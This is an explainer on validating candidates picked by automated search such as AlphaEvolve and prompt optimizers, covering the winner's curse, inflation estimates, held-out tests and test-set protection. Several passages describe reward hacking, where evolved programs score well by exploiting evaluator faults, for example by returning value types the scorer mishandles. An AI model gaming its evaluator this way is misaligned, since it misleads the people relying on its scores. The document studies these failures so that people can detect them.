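# Validating a candidate chosen by automated search: held-out tests, expert review, hardware and deployment measurement

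## What a search score shows about the candidate it selects

In automated search, software generates many possible solutions to a problem, scores each one and keeps those with the best scores. Engineers and scientists use it to look for faster algorithms, smaller chip circuits, better prompts for language models and new molecules. Validation then checks whether the top-scoring solution is as good as its score suggests. Often it is worse, and this can happen even when the scoring software has no faults.

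A toy case shows how. Take 1,000 programs that answer yes/no questions by guessing at random, and give each of them the same 20 questions. For one program there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 1,140 have exactly 17 right, 190 have 18, 20 have 19 and one has all 20. So for a single program

P(17 or more right) = (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.00129,

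or about 1 in 776. The chance that all 1,000 programs fall short of 17 is (1 − 0.00129)^1000, roughly 0.28, which leaves about a 72% chance that at least one program gets 17 or more right. On 20 new questions that program should get about 10 right, like any other guesser. With only 10 programs in the contest, the chance of a score of 17 or more would be about 1%; with 100 it would be 12%, and with 10,000 it would be close to certainty. A score of 17 therefore means little until one knows how many programs competed for it.

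Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, use the term "multiple comparison procedure" for any method that scores several items and selects the one with the highest score. Unlike in the toy case, solutions in most real searches differ in quality, and the top scorer is usually better than the average one, but its score still includes any luck that helped it rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option should on average fall short of its estimate even when the estimates are unbiased, an effect also called the winner's curse.

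### The search loop

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is a convenient example of how a modern search runs. It uses large language models (LLMs), which produce text and code from a written prompt, to rewrite computer programs. The user supplies three things, which Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list as a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program (typically a naive one) and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in these steps:

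1. The software draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from those programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. An LLM proposes an edit to the parent, and applying the edit gives a new program.
4. The evaluation function runs the new program and returns one or more numbers.
5. The new program enters the database with its numbers, and later cycles can draw on it.

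A *candidate* is anything that a search proposes and scores. In AlphaEvolve the candidates are programs; in other searches they may be circuits or molecules. The *evaluator* is the code, simulator or procedure that scores candidates during the search, and the *fitness score* is the number it returns, which the search is designed to increase. The *search set* is the set of cases the evaluator uses to score candidates (the 20 questions, in the toy example).

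In the notation of *EvoX* (2026), the evaluator gives each candidate x a score s(x), and a database D_t holds every candidate up to step t. When the search stops, the simplest rule is to return the candidate in the database with the largest s(x). *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) describes this as a common approach in this family of systems and gives FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, as an example. The rule guarantees that no other candidate in the database scored higher, but not that the selected candidate will perform well outside the evaluator used in the search.

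Bäuerle and colleagues report that an AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of competing programs. That number should not go into the formula for the guessers, because those 1,000 programs were independent of one another, whereas candidates in a search loop descend from earlier high scorers and resemble them. This resemblance reduces the number of separate tries. Feedback, however, can inflate the winning score, because each cycle starts from what has already scored well on the same cases, and a lucky or ill-founded feature can pass from parent to offspring.

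How much a score shows about a candidate also depends on the task. In a search for the largest graph (a network of points and links) with a certain property, the evaluator runs the candidate program to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. If the check is exact, the score is the quantity the mathematician wanted. The same holds for the arrangement of 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions that Novikov and colleagues report. The only question is whether the spheres fit without overlap, and there are no other cases on which the arrangement might do worse. By contrast, a rule for assigning jobs to computers is scored on a sample of jobs, usually in a simulator, but its value depends on how well it handles future jobs. Most problems with search scores involve candidates of this second kind.

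### Four reasons why a winner can disappoint

Suppose a search produces such a scheduling rule, and the evaluator scores it by simulating one week of past jobs. In use, the rule wastes far more computing capacity than its score implied. There are four quite different explanations.

The selected rule may have scored well by luck. If the simulator draws job arrival times at random, one run can be easier than another, and the search will have kept the rule that was tested on the easier run. Timing measurements on a busy machine also vary from run to run. Bäuerle and colleagues observed AlphaEvolve runs in which the score rose gradually by chance, without real progress.

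A second explanation is that the rule fits the search cases too closely. It may contain thresholds that suit that week, or even a list of that week's largest jobs. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), on AI systems that design algorithms for computer systems, gives the example of scheduling policies for spot machines, which are cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at short notice. The policies failed on availability patterns outside the evaluation data.

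The evaluator itself may be faulty or incomplete. For example, the simulator might not count jobs that the rule drops, so dropping every awkward job would raise the score. An *exploit* is a way for a candidate to score well through such a fault without doing the task; much of the literature calls this "reward hacking". *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) traces the problem to an incompletely or incorrectly specified fitness function. Random edits and selection by score are enough to find the fault, without any intention to cheat. The fault can be subtle, as when a mathematical condition must hold at every point of a line but the evaluator tests only a finite grid of points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) mentions approximations of this kind among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found. Locking the evaluator's file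 does not help much. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the user's evaluation function, yet its candidates have sometimes raised their scores by returning a type of value that the function was not written to handle.

Finally, the conditions of use may differ from those of the test. The simulator may accurately model last year's machines, but the company has since bought new ones. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) warns that a search can overfit to its evaluation tool, including the tool's models of the radio channel and the hardware on which it runs the candidates. Whether the problem is a faulty evaluator or a change of conditions depends partly on what the builder claimed the evaluator would model. A simulator is faulty if it misrepresents the machines it claims to model, but not merely because the company now uses different ones.

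Simple experiments can separate these four causes. If the score drops when the same candidate runs again on the same cases, luck is the likely cause. If the score holds on the rerun but drops on new cases of the same kind, the candidate is fitted to the search set. Both experiments can miss an evaluator fault, because the same faulty code scores the new cases too. Detecting it requires scoring the candidate by a sound method. A gap that appears only where the candidate is put to use points to changed conditions. Rerunning does not always separate luck from fit. If each guesser in the toy case took its guesses from a fixed random seed, the winner would score 17 on every rerun, and only new questions would show that the score was luck.

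*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offers a related division into four variants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. The variants are selection for noise in the measure, movement into extreme regions where the measure no longer tracks the goal, a mistaken view of cause and effect, and manipulation by agents with other aims. Selection for noise corresponds closely to luck. The other variants are harder to match to the scheduling example, where a rule that drops jobs could count as a move into an extreme region or as something close to manipulation. The division by luck, fit, evaluator and conditions is more practical for choosing a test, because each calls for different evidence.

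### What makes evidence independent

*Independent evidence* is a measurement of the candidate that did not influence the search and does not share the evaluator's likely errors. Few measurements fully meet both conditions. Four questions help establish how closely a given measurement meets them.

Scoring the winner again on the search set can show that the evaluator is noisy, but showing that the winner is overfitted to that set takes new cases. Near-copies of the old cases are little better than the search set for this purpose. If next week's job records come from the same customers running the same nightly programs, a rule overfitted to those customers will still score well.

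If the original evaluator also scores the new test cases, its faults will affect those scores too. A second evaluator helps to the extent that its errors differ from the original's, and two programs written to the same mistaken specification may well agree. This is why *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) gives separate advice for overfitting (varied tests and separate validation sets) and reward hacking (robust evaluators and tighter limits on what the LLM may edit).

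A check is independent of the search only if its result stayed hidden from the search and its operators, and many useful checks don't meet this condition. AlphaEvolve can put candidates through a series of increasingly difficult tests, and it can have an LLM grade qualities such as simplicity. Both may improve the search, but because they are part of it, the search has already selected for good results on them. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* proposes an intermediate kind of check, a second tool used only to detect candidates that have begun to overfit, so that the search does not refine them further. The search cannot optimize that tool's score directly, but every surviving candidate has passed it, so the final winner needs some other test.

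The people running a search can also carry information from its results back into it. The 11 mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues followed ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, revising their problem statements and scoring functions as results came in. This is ordinary good practice when searching for an exact construction, but it is dangerous with a test set. If an engineer looks at the test result, adjusts the evaluator and restarts the search, the test has influenced the search even if no software ever read the test file. The *validation boundary* is the point after which results are no longer used to guide the search, and it has to apply to the engineer as well as the software.

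The last question is whether the check uses a different kind of measurement from the search. A power meter on a finished chip does not rely on the assumptions built into a power simulator. A proof that a program is correct for all inputs is a different kind of evidence from a run on random inputs. Measurement in live use is another kind, as when Google measured AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule across its data centres after release. Changing the kind of measurement protects best against errors that nobody has thought of, because nobody has to guess where the evaluator is wrong. It is also usually the slowest and most expensive of the four to arrange.

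### Which check can detect which failure

Five kinds of check supply most of the evidence. A held-out test scores the candidate on cases from outside the search. An exploit check examines the candidate and the evaluator for ways to score without doing the task. In expert review, a specialist studies the candidate and the claims made for it. Physical measurement measures the candidate on real hardware or in a laboratory, and deployment measurement does so in live use. In the table, "yes" means that the check can detect the failure if done well and with enough data.

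| Failure | Held-out tests | Exploit checks | Expert review | Physical measurement | Deployment measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in a noisy score | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes, with repeated measurements | Yes, with enough data |
| Fit to the search cases | Yes | Partly: can find hard-coded answers | Partly: can spot suspicious special cases | Only if the cases are new | Yes |
| Faulty or incomplete evaluator | Only if the scoring code is separate | Yes | Partly: depends on whether the fault leaves a visible trace | Yes, for quantities the instruments record | Partly: depends on what the live metrics cover |
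| Different conditions of use | Only if the cases come from the conditions of use | No | Partly: can name conditions that the test left out | Partly: only for conditions the set-up reproduces | Yes, for conditions that occur during the measurement |

The entry most likely to mislead is the one for held-out tests against a faulty evaluator. The scheduling rule that drops awkward jobs will drop them in new weeks too, and the same simulator will score the rule just as highly. The held-out score should therefore closely match the search score, and that match can be mistaken for confirmation. Expert review has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A specialist who reads the rule may notice at once that it discards jobs, but has little chance of telling a rule that scored well by chance from a good one, because the two can look equally sensible.

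Deployment measurement covers more than the other checks but doesn't replace them. It comes last because any harm then falls on real users or machines, and because a small gain can take a long time to show in a noisy live system. Live metrics can also miss faults. If the data centre's dashboard counts finished jobs and nobody records the dropped ones, the rule's fault can persist after release.

The "yes" for held-out tests against luck also assumes that only one candidate, or very few, takes the test. If all 1,000 guessers answered a second set of 20 questions and someone picked the best, the chance that the best guesser scored 17 or more would again be 72%.

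## Estimating how far selection has inflated the score

In most real searches, part of the winner's lead is real and the rest is luck. The size of each part depends on how many candidates competed, how much they differ in true quality and how noisy their scores are. With rough values for these, an engineer can estimate the *inflation* before running any new tests. Inflation is a candidate's fitness score minus its score on cases never used to select it.

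### Deriving the winner's curse

Suppose a search scores K candidates on the same n cases. A candidate's true quality is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of cases, and its measured score is that quality plus an error. Assume that the true qualities and errors are all independent and normally distributed, that the qualities have standard deviation s, and that the errors have mean zero and standard deviation e.

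1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).
2. Let κ_K be the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate is therefore κ_K·√(s² + e²).
3. Differences in true quality account for s² of the total variance s² + e². With normal distributions, the same fraction of any candidate's measured lead is real on average. A candidate that scores x points above the mean is, on average, x·s²/(s² + e²) points better than the mean. This holds at every score, including the top one.

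Multiplying the lead in step 2 by the fraction in step 3 gives the real lead, and the remainder is inflation:

expected real lead = κ_K·s²/√(s² + e²)

expected inflation = κ_K·e²/√(s² + e²)

This is Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse for normal distributions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive it for language models that rewrite their own instructions, and credit Smith and Winkler. They also note that animal breeders use an equation of the same form, in which offspring inherit only the heritable fraction of their selected parents' advantage. The formula also applies to live experiments when a company launches the best of several changes.

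Suppose 16 candidates have true qualities with a spread of s = 2 percentage points, and the error variance is 0.1 per case, which is roughly its value when any two candidates get different results on one case in five. With 64 cases, e = √(0.1/64) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points, twice the spread in quality. The measured scores then have a spread of about 4.4 points, and the winner's expected lead is 1.77 × 4.43 ≈ 7.8 points. Only about 20% of that lead, or 1.6 points, reflects higher true quality.

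| Cases in the search set | Error e (points) | Measured lead | Real lead | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 256 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 51% |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 80% |

As the search set grows, the winning candidate's score on that set falls, but the search selects a better candidate. A team that sees its best score drop after enlarging the search set may well have made progress.

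An engineer can estimate s and e from the search's own records if they include every candidate's result on every case. For each pair of candidates, the engineer computes the variance across cases of the difference between their results, then averages these variances and divides by 2n to get e². Subtracting e² from the variance of the candidates' measured scores gives s². Hu and Tang tested a version of this method in nine settings, and its estimate of the real share was off by 0.10 on average. An estimate from a single run is much less precise. With 16 cases, its standard deviation was 0.12 to 0.21, too large to distinguish a real share of 6% from one of 20%.

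Selection can inflate a score even when candidates arrive one at a time. Many searches keep a new candidate whenever it scores higher than the current one. Suppose the new candidate is really worse by e. It will still score higher about 16% of the time, and when it does, its error averages 1.53e. If e is 4 points, a change that does 4 points of harm will, when accepted, show an average gain of about 2 points.

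### What counts towards K

K includes every candidate that could have won, even those in runs the team later abandoned. Search software makes random choices that depend on a starting number, the seed, and engineers often run several seeds and keep the best result. Suppose a team runs ten searches of 100 candidates each, on 64 cases with the values above, and reports the best of the ten winners. K is then 1,000. Compared with a single search, the expected measured lead rises from 11.1 to 14.4 points, while the real lead rises only from 2.3 to 2.9.

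In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three LLM-driven search strategies on five tasks, with 40 seeds per strategy and 200 iterations per seed. The expected best score rose with the number of seeds, and a single seed was an unreliable guide to which strategy was best. On a task of planning data transfers between clouds, the EvoX strategy ranked last with one seed and first with 40. The evaluator for that task is deterministic, so the rise was not due to timing noise or a lucky draw of test cases, although the programs may still have overfitted the particular test cases. More seeds give a search more chances to find a fault in the evaluator as well as more chances to be lucky, and on another task the extra seeds produced a program that won by exploiting the evaluator.

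An exact count of candidates is not very important, because κ_K grows slowly. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises it only from 3.24 to 3.85. For the same reason, counting related candidates as independent causes only limited error. Feedback from earlier scores is a bigger problem for the formula, and its effect has to be measured experimentally.

### Inflation in systems that rewrite prompts

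In most of Hu and Tang's runs, a small language model (Qwen2.5, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters) rewrote the instruction it then followed. In each of 20 rounds, the model received the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and proposed four new versions. A "greedy" rule adopted the best new version if it scored higher than the current one on the search set. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). For each task, Hu and Tang set aside 600 items that the loop never used for selection or feedback.

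They fixed their hypotheses and tests in a written plan before the main runs, but finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs started, when 16 of 336 were complete. Each condition had eight seeds. The table gives averages for the greedy rule in percentage points, with the gain measured on the 600 held-out items.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 search items | Inflation, 256 search items | Real gain, 16 search items | Real gain, 256 search items |
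|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 search items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 is still the most striking case because, with 16 items, the fitness score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. The larger search set also produced better instructions on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K was too small to treat as an improvement.

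Luck matters so much here partly because good candidates are rare. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items. After the first rewrite of the one-sentence starting instruction, only 4 to 39% of new candidates improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

They then tested two existing prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with newer Qwen models. The better measure for these is *overstatement*, the gain over the starting prompt on the search set minus the gain on unused cases. A small search set can happen to be easy or hard for the starting prompt too, and comparing gains removes that effect.

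GEPA improves prompts by having a language model reflect on failures, and returns the candidate that scores best on a set of items it reuses throughout the search. After 2,250 item evaluations with a 16-item set, the reported gains were 45.0 points on TREC and 22.5 on Banking77, but the real gains were 18.5 and 3.7. With a 256-item set, the reported gain was 1.9 points too low on TREC and 3.7 too high on Banking77. When GEPA started from a prompt that was already good, the reported gains with the 16-item set were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. The gains in the original GEPA paper were measured on separate test sets, so this inflation doesn't affect them.

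GEPA's real gains were no larger with a 256-item search set than with a 16-item one. At the same budget, the 16-item runs had collected 91 programs and the 256-item runs only 9, because scoring on fewer items was noisier but left room for much more searching. A small search set can therefore be reasonable for finding a candidate, although its scores are a very poor measure of how good that candidate is.

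MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed list of proposed instructions, so using a smaller set of items does not give it more instructions to choose from. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77, the 16-item runs returned prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although the reported gain was 5.0 points.

The formula is accurate enough for an engineer to know whether to expect one point of inflation or ten, but these results show that it can err in either direction. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the formula's value. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA's pool of programs has already survived selection on the same items, which the formula ignores. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 items, the formula's estimate was too high, at 9.0 points compared with the observed 5.5.

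### Stricter acceptance rules and a small audit

In the main runs, Hu and Tang tried three stricter acceptance rules, which might stop bad changes from getting in by luck. One required a statistically significant improvement. Another, a "Bayes gate", used a pilot run to estimate how often proposals help and by how much, and accepted a change only if its expected real effect was positive. The third chose a candidate on half of the search set and kept it only if it also won on the other half.

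The stricter rules helped with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than the greedy rule. The benefit disappeared over whole runs that reused the same 16 items. The Bayes gate finished 2.1 points below the greedy rule (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and choosing on one half of the items and confirming on the other finished 1.6 points below. The significance test was so strict that it missed 7.4 points of real gain on TREC for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.

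A possible reason is that the greedy rule is stricter than it looks. The current instruction was selected partly because it got lucky on these items, and a later candidate without the same luck has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". Lock-in would also reject some real improvements. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not isolate the mechanism.

Hu and Tang made the reported gain much more accurate with a small audit after the search. They scored the starting instruction and the current one after 19 rounds on 64 items not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item loop nominally uses on its candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 search items, the loop overestimated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error to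 5.7 points.

That is still large compared with an average real gain of 6.2 points. With 128 audit items the error was 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that it takes a few hundred items to tell apart gains of a few points. The audit stays unbiased only while nobody uses its result to choose again, though there are theoretical bounds on how fast repeated use makes a test set less reliable.

### When the bias is small

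Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found far less inflation in their own search tool, Orcetra. It tries standard machine-learning models on a table of data and keeps the best one it finds within a time limit. The original version scored every candidate on the test rows and reported the highest score, so the test rows served as its search set.

In a corrected version, Zhang and Zhao had the tool choose candidates using separate validation rows, while still recording each candidate's test score. They then compared the best test score so far with the test score of the candidate that did best on the validation rows. Averaged over 58 classification datasets, the difference was 0.11 accuracy points after 2 candidates, 0.13 after 10 and 0.27 after 80. Their theoretical upper bound was 1.30 points, about five times the difference measured after 80 candidates.

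Much of the contrast with Hu and Tang is due to the number of cases. Orcetra's classification tasks had a median of 6,000 test rows, compared with 16 items in the worst prompt runs. With 6,000 cases and 80 candidates, and s still at 2 points, the worked example gives an expected inflation of about 0.2 points. The match with 0.27 is partly coincidental, since the other values do not come from Orcetra, but the formula does predict a small inflation.

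The bound is loose because it uses the standard error of a single model's accuracy. Most of that error comes from which rows ended up in the test set, and an easy set of rows raises every candidate's score. Only rows that some candidates get right and others get wrong can change the ranking. The bound also replaces κ_K with the approximation √(2 ln K), which is 2.72 for 40 candidates, while the exact value is about 2.16.

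On two thirds of the datasets, the model selected on the validation rows also had the top test score, so selecting on the test rows gained nothing. The average difference comes from the remaining third, where the difference reached 3.25 points on one dataset.

The figure of 0.27 should be treated with some caution. Few searches reached 80 candidates (the median was 16), so the last point on the curve partly reflects shorter runs. The bound measures the winner's lead over an average candidate, while the observed difference is a lead over a candidate that was already well chosen. This explains some of the gap between the two. The paper also has placeholders for several figures, marked as waiting for the corrected run to finish.

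Whether such a bias matters depends on the claim. Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two competitors was 0.10 accuracy points, less than the average bias. Changing only the selection rule cut the share of datasets that it won from 37.5% to 32.7%. (Its share fell much further in the full rerun, from 59.4% to 34.3%, but mainly because the original comparison had let Orcetra use more computing time.)

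The inflation is small when the error e is well below the real spread s, which usually happens when there are many cases or when candidates seldom differ on a case by chance. It is then roughly κ_K·e²/s, and doubling the number of cases halves it. When e is much larger than s, the inflation is closer to κ_K·e, and halving it takes four times as many cases.

### Correcting the score without new data

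When new cases are hard to obtain, the existing scores can be corrected statistically. The simplest correction multiplies the winner's lead by the estimated share of it that is real. Hu and Tang applied this shrinkage to each accepted change in the 151 runs with 16 items. The average bias fell from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error was still 10.7 points because the correction was too strong on some tasks and too weak on others. An audit with only 16 fresh items had the same typical error. Shrinkage also cannot detect luck that all the candidates share, because it is based on differences between them.

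*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) corrects the uncertainty range instead. A range of ±1.96e around the score contains the true quality 95% of the time for a candidate picked in advance, but less often for a winner. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, widens the ranges until all K are likely to be right at once, which for 16 candidates means about ±2.96e. This makes the winner's range valid, but needlessly wide if most candidates never had a chance of winning.

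Their "zoom correction" concentrates the allowance for error on the candidates near the top. If the winner stands far above the rest, its range shrinks towards ±1.96e. If the Bonferroni ranges of the best and worst candidates overlap, the zoom range is the same as Bonferroni's. In between, the range extends further below the winner's score than above it, which is appropriate because the score is probably too high. The method needs a limit on how large errors are likely to be, but the candidates' errors don't have to be independent.

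In the worked example with 64 cases, the best and worst candidates would typically be about 16 points apart and the Bonferroni range is ±11.7 points, so zooming in doesn't narrow the range. The range for the winner's 7.8-point lead is −3.9 to 19.5 points, which is valid but includes zero, so it doesn't show whether the winner is better than average.

Such corrections allow every case to be used for choosing a candidate. Splitting the data leaves only part of it for selection, which Zrnic and Fithian note can lead to a worse choice. However, their method assumes that the scores are unbiased measurements of a given list of candidates. A search loop breaks that assumption when it builds later candidates from ones that scored well by luck on the same cases. An audit on fresh cases avoids the problem and requires no estimate of K, s or e.

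### Why splitting the data can still fail

Testing on fresh cases removes the winner's curse only if someone can observe how the candidate performs on them, which is often impossible. Suppose the candidate is a policy for assigning refugees to cities. Past records include whether each person found work in the city where they were sent, but not whether they would have found work elsewhere. Analysts therefore train a model to predict the missing outcomes and score the policy on its predictions. As a safeguard, many split the data, choosing the policy with a model trained on one half and scoring it with a model trained on the other.

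Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that this safeguard can fail. They construct cases where the model is accurate on held-out historical data, past assignments were random and the analyst splits the sample, yet the reported benefit is false and can be arbitrarily large. The safeguard fails in these cases because the model is misspecified, meaning that its form cannot match reality.

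Suppose a shop gives random discounts, nearly all between 0 and 20%. Each point of discount up to 20 brings one extra sale per hundred customers, and further points bring none. A straight-line model trained on half of the shop's records fits them almost perfectly. An optimiser uses this model to find the discount that sells most, with a ceiling of 50%. It picks 50%, where the model predicts about 50 extra sales per hundred customers but the true number is 20. A second straight-line model, trained on the other half of the records, also predicts about 50. Splitting the records removes the inflation that comes from choosing and scoring a discount on the same data, but both models still wrongly assume a straight line, and the optimiser chose the discount where that assumption inflates the prediction most. Each point added to the ceiling would increase the overestimate by about one sale per hundred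 customers.

More flexible models have a related weakness. Regularisation, which they use to avoid overfitting, pulls predictions towards a default where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues show that this pull can also create an arbitrarily large false gain, even when the model family includes the true relationship. They then simulated refugee matching with realistic data in which no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still produced a stable estimated gain in employment of around 60%, within the 22 to 75% range in published studies. The simulation does not show that the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique privately, one of the original teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a predictive model.

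Such estimates are possible when past assignments were random with known probabilities. In the shop, a few customers will have received a 50% discount by chance, and their actual purchases in the held-out half show its effect. The general method, inverse probability weighting, uses only the past decisions that agree with the new policy and gives more weight to those that were less probable. Its estimates are unbiased, but very noisy when few decisions agree.

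A held-out test is more reliable for a program, because the program can run on each new case. If an accurate check marks each result right or wrong, the fraction marked right is an unbiased estimate of the program's success rate on cases of that kind. This guarantee is lost when a learned model predicts the result, such as how strongly a new molecule binds to its target. Training a second predictor on separate data does not restore it if both predictors err in the same direction on the unusual molecules that the search tends to select. Holding out cases addresses luck and overfitting for such candidates, but someone still has to measure the actual outcome for at least some of them.

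## Reserving test evidence before the search and limiting its reuse

A team can test the winning candidate on fresh cases only if it set some aside before the search began. It has to decide in advance which cases to reserve, how many, who may see them, and what result will count as success.

### Dividing the cases

The team divides its cases into a search set, a selection set and a final test set. When the search stops, the team scores the finalists on the selection set, which the search never used, and picks one. It then measures that candidate on the final test set, which neither step used.

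Two sets are not enough, because choosing among finalists brings back the winner's curse on a smaller scale. Suppose five finalists are equally good and any two of them get different results on 10% of cases. With 300 selection cases, the error e is about 1.3 percentage points and κ_5 is 1.16, so the best of the five scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. This overestimate doesn't matter for the choice, but it is half of a 3-point gain the team might want to report.

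A random split works when the cases are unrelated. Related cases, such as runs of the same customer's nightly program, should stay in one set. The right grouping depends on how people will use the candidate. A scheduling rule for future jobs needs a split by time, with the latest weeks in the final test set, and a rule for new customers needs a split by customer. If a solver has to handle new kinds of problem, the final test set needs whole problem families excluded from the search.

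Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes, small classifiers run on a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took ordinary user traffic for training from one Google product and traffic for validation and testing from another. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets. They also tested on very long prompts, although most of the probes had trained only on shorter ones. A standard attention probe missed 10% of the attacks in short test prompts and 88% of those in long ones, a gap that testing only on short prompts would not have revealed.

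When a candidate fails this kind of test, the cause may be the change of conditions rather than overfitting. A second test set, drawn at random from the same sources as the search set, helps distinguish the two.

Related cases in a test set also provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. If each customer contributes m cases and results from the same customer have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated cases. With ten jobs per customer and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 860 jobs from 86 customers estimate the average about as precisely as 230 unrelated jobs.

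### How many cases the final test needs

The most efficient test runs the old and new versions on the same cases. Give each case +1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they do equally well. Let q be the share of cases on which the versions differ and Δ the true gain. The expected value for one case is Δ. The expected square is q, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance for one case is therefore q − Δ², and the standard error of the measured gain over n unrelated cases is

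√((q − Δ²)/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gain when the measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time (80% power), the true gain must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85·(q − Δ²)/Δ².

With q = 0.10 and a true gain of 3 points, this comes to about 860 cases. The new version would typically win 56 of them, lose 30 and tie on the rest.

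| Share of cases that differ (q) | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 860 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 1,740 | 620 |
| 40% | 31,400 | 3,480 | 1,250 |

Running the two versions on separate cases would require far more cases, about 2,600 for each version with success rates of 80% and 83%. For measurements such as running time, the variance of the per-case differences replaces q − Δ².

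The team can estimate q from the search set by comparing the baseline with an early candidate. It should set the size of the final test set first, then divide the remaining cases between search and selection. Hu and Tang's GEPA runs showed that a small search set can be enough to find good candidates, but confirming a small gain requires a larger final test set. Even their 64-item audit had a typical error of 5.7 points.

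### Fixing the baseline and the acceptance rule

The apparent size of a gain depends on the baseline. In *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution*, Dubey, Rana and colleagues (2026) evolved the code around vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to make them better at reading charts. On 128 questions, the evolved program for one model scored 58.6%, compared with 38.3% for the deliberately naive starting program and 56.3% for a hand-tuned program. The gain is 20 points over the starting program and 2.3 points, or three questions, over the hand-tuned one. Even if the evolved and hand-tuned programs differed on only 10% of questions, the standard error of the gain between them would be 2.8 points.

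Before the search starts, the team should write down the baseline, the smallest gain worth having, the main metric and the acceptance rule. Otherwise it can later pick whichever metric or subgroup came out well. The baseline should normally be the version the candidate would replace. The smallest gain worth having depends on the expense and effort of the replacement, including the work of maintaining unfamiliar code.

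For example, a team might commit to running the candidate and the current version once on 860 cases, counting crashes and timeouts as failures, and to adopting the candidate only if the 95% interval for its gain lies above zero. With this sample size and q = 0.10, a measured gain of about 2.1 points is enough to pass. If 3 points is the smallest gain worth having, the rule should not also require a measured gain of 3 points, because a candidate with a true gain of exactly 3 points would then fail half the time.

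The final test set needs to be stored where neither the search software nor its operators can read it, such as in a separate account held by a colleague. The colleague receives a frozen copy of the candidate, runs the test, reports the result and logs the date. Public benchmarks are harder to protect, since the LLM that writes the candidates may have been trained on the answers. Cases created after the model's training ended avoid that problem.

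### When a held-out score guides the search

A search may have used a data set even if it is called "held-out". To check, the reader has to find out whether each score affects the choice of parents, the LLM's prompt or the choice of the final program.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists out-of-sample validation among the performance tests an evaluator can run. AlphaEvolve then "hill climbs" on the combined performance score. Scoring candidates on data they did not train on may well produce better candidates, but it makes the validation data part of the search set.

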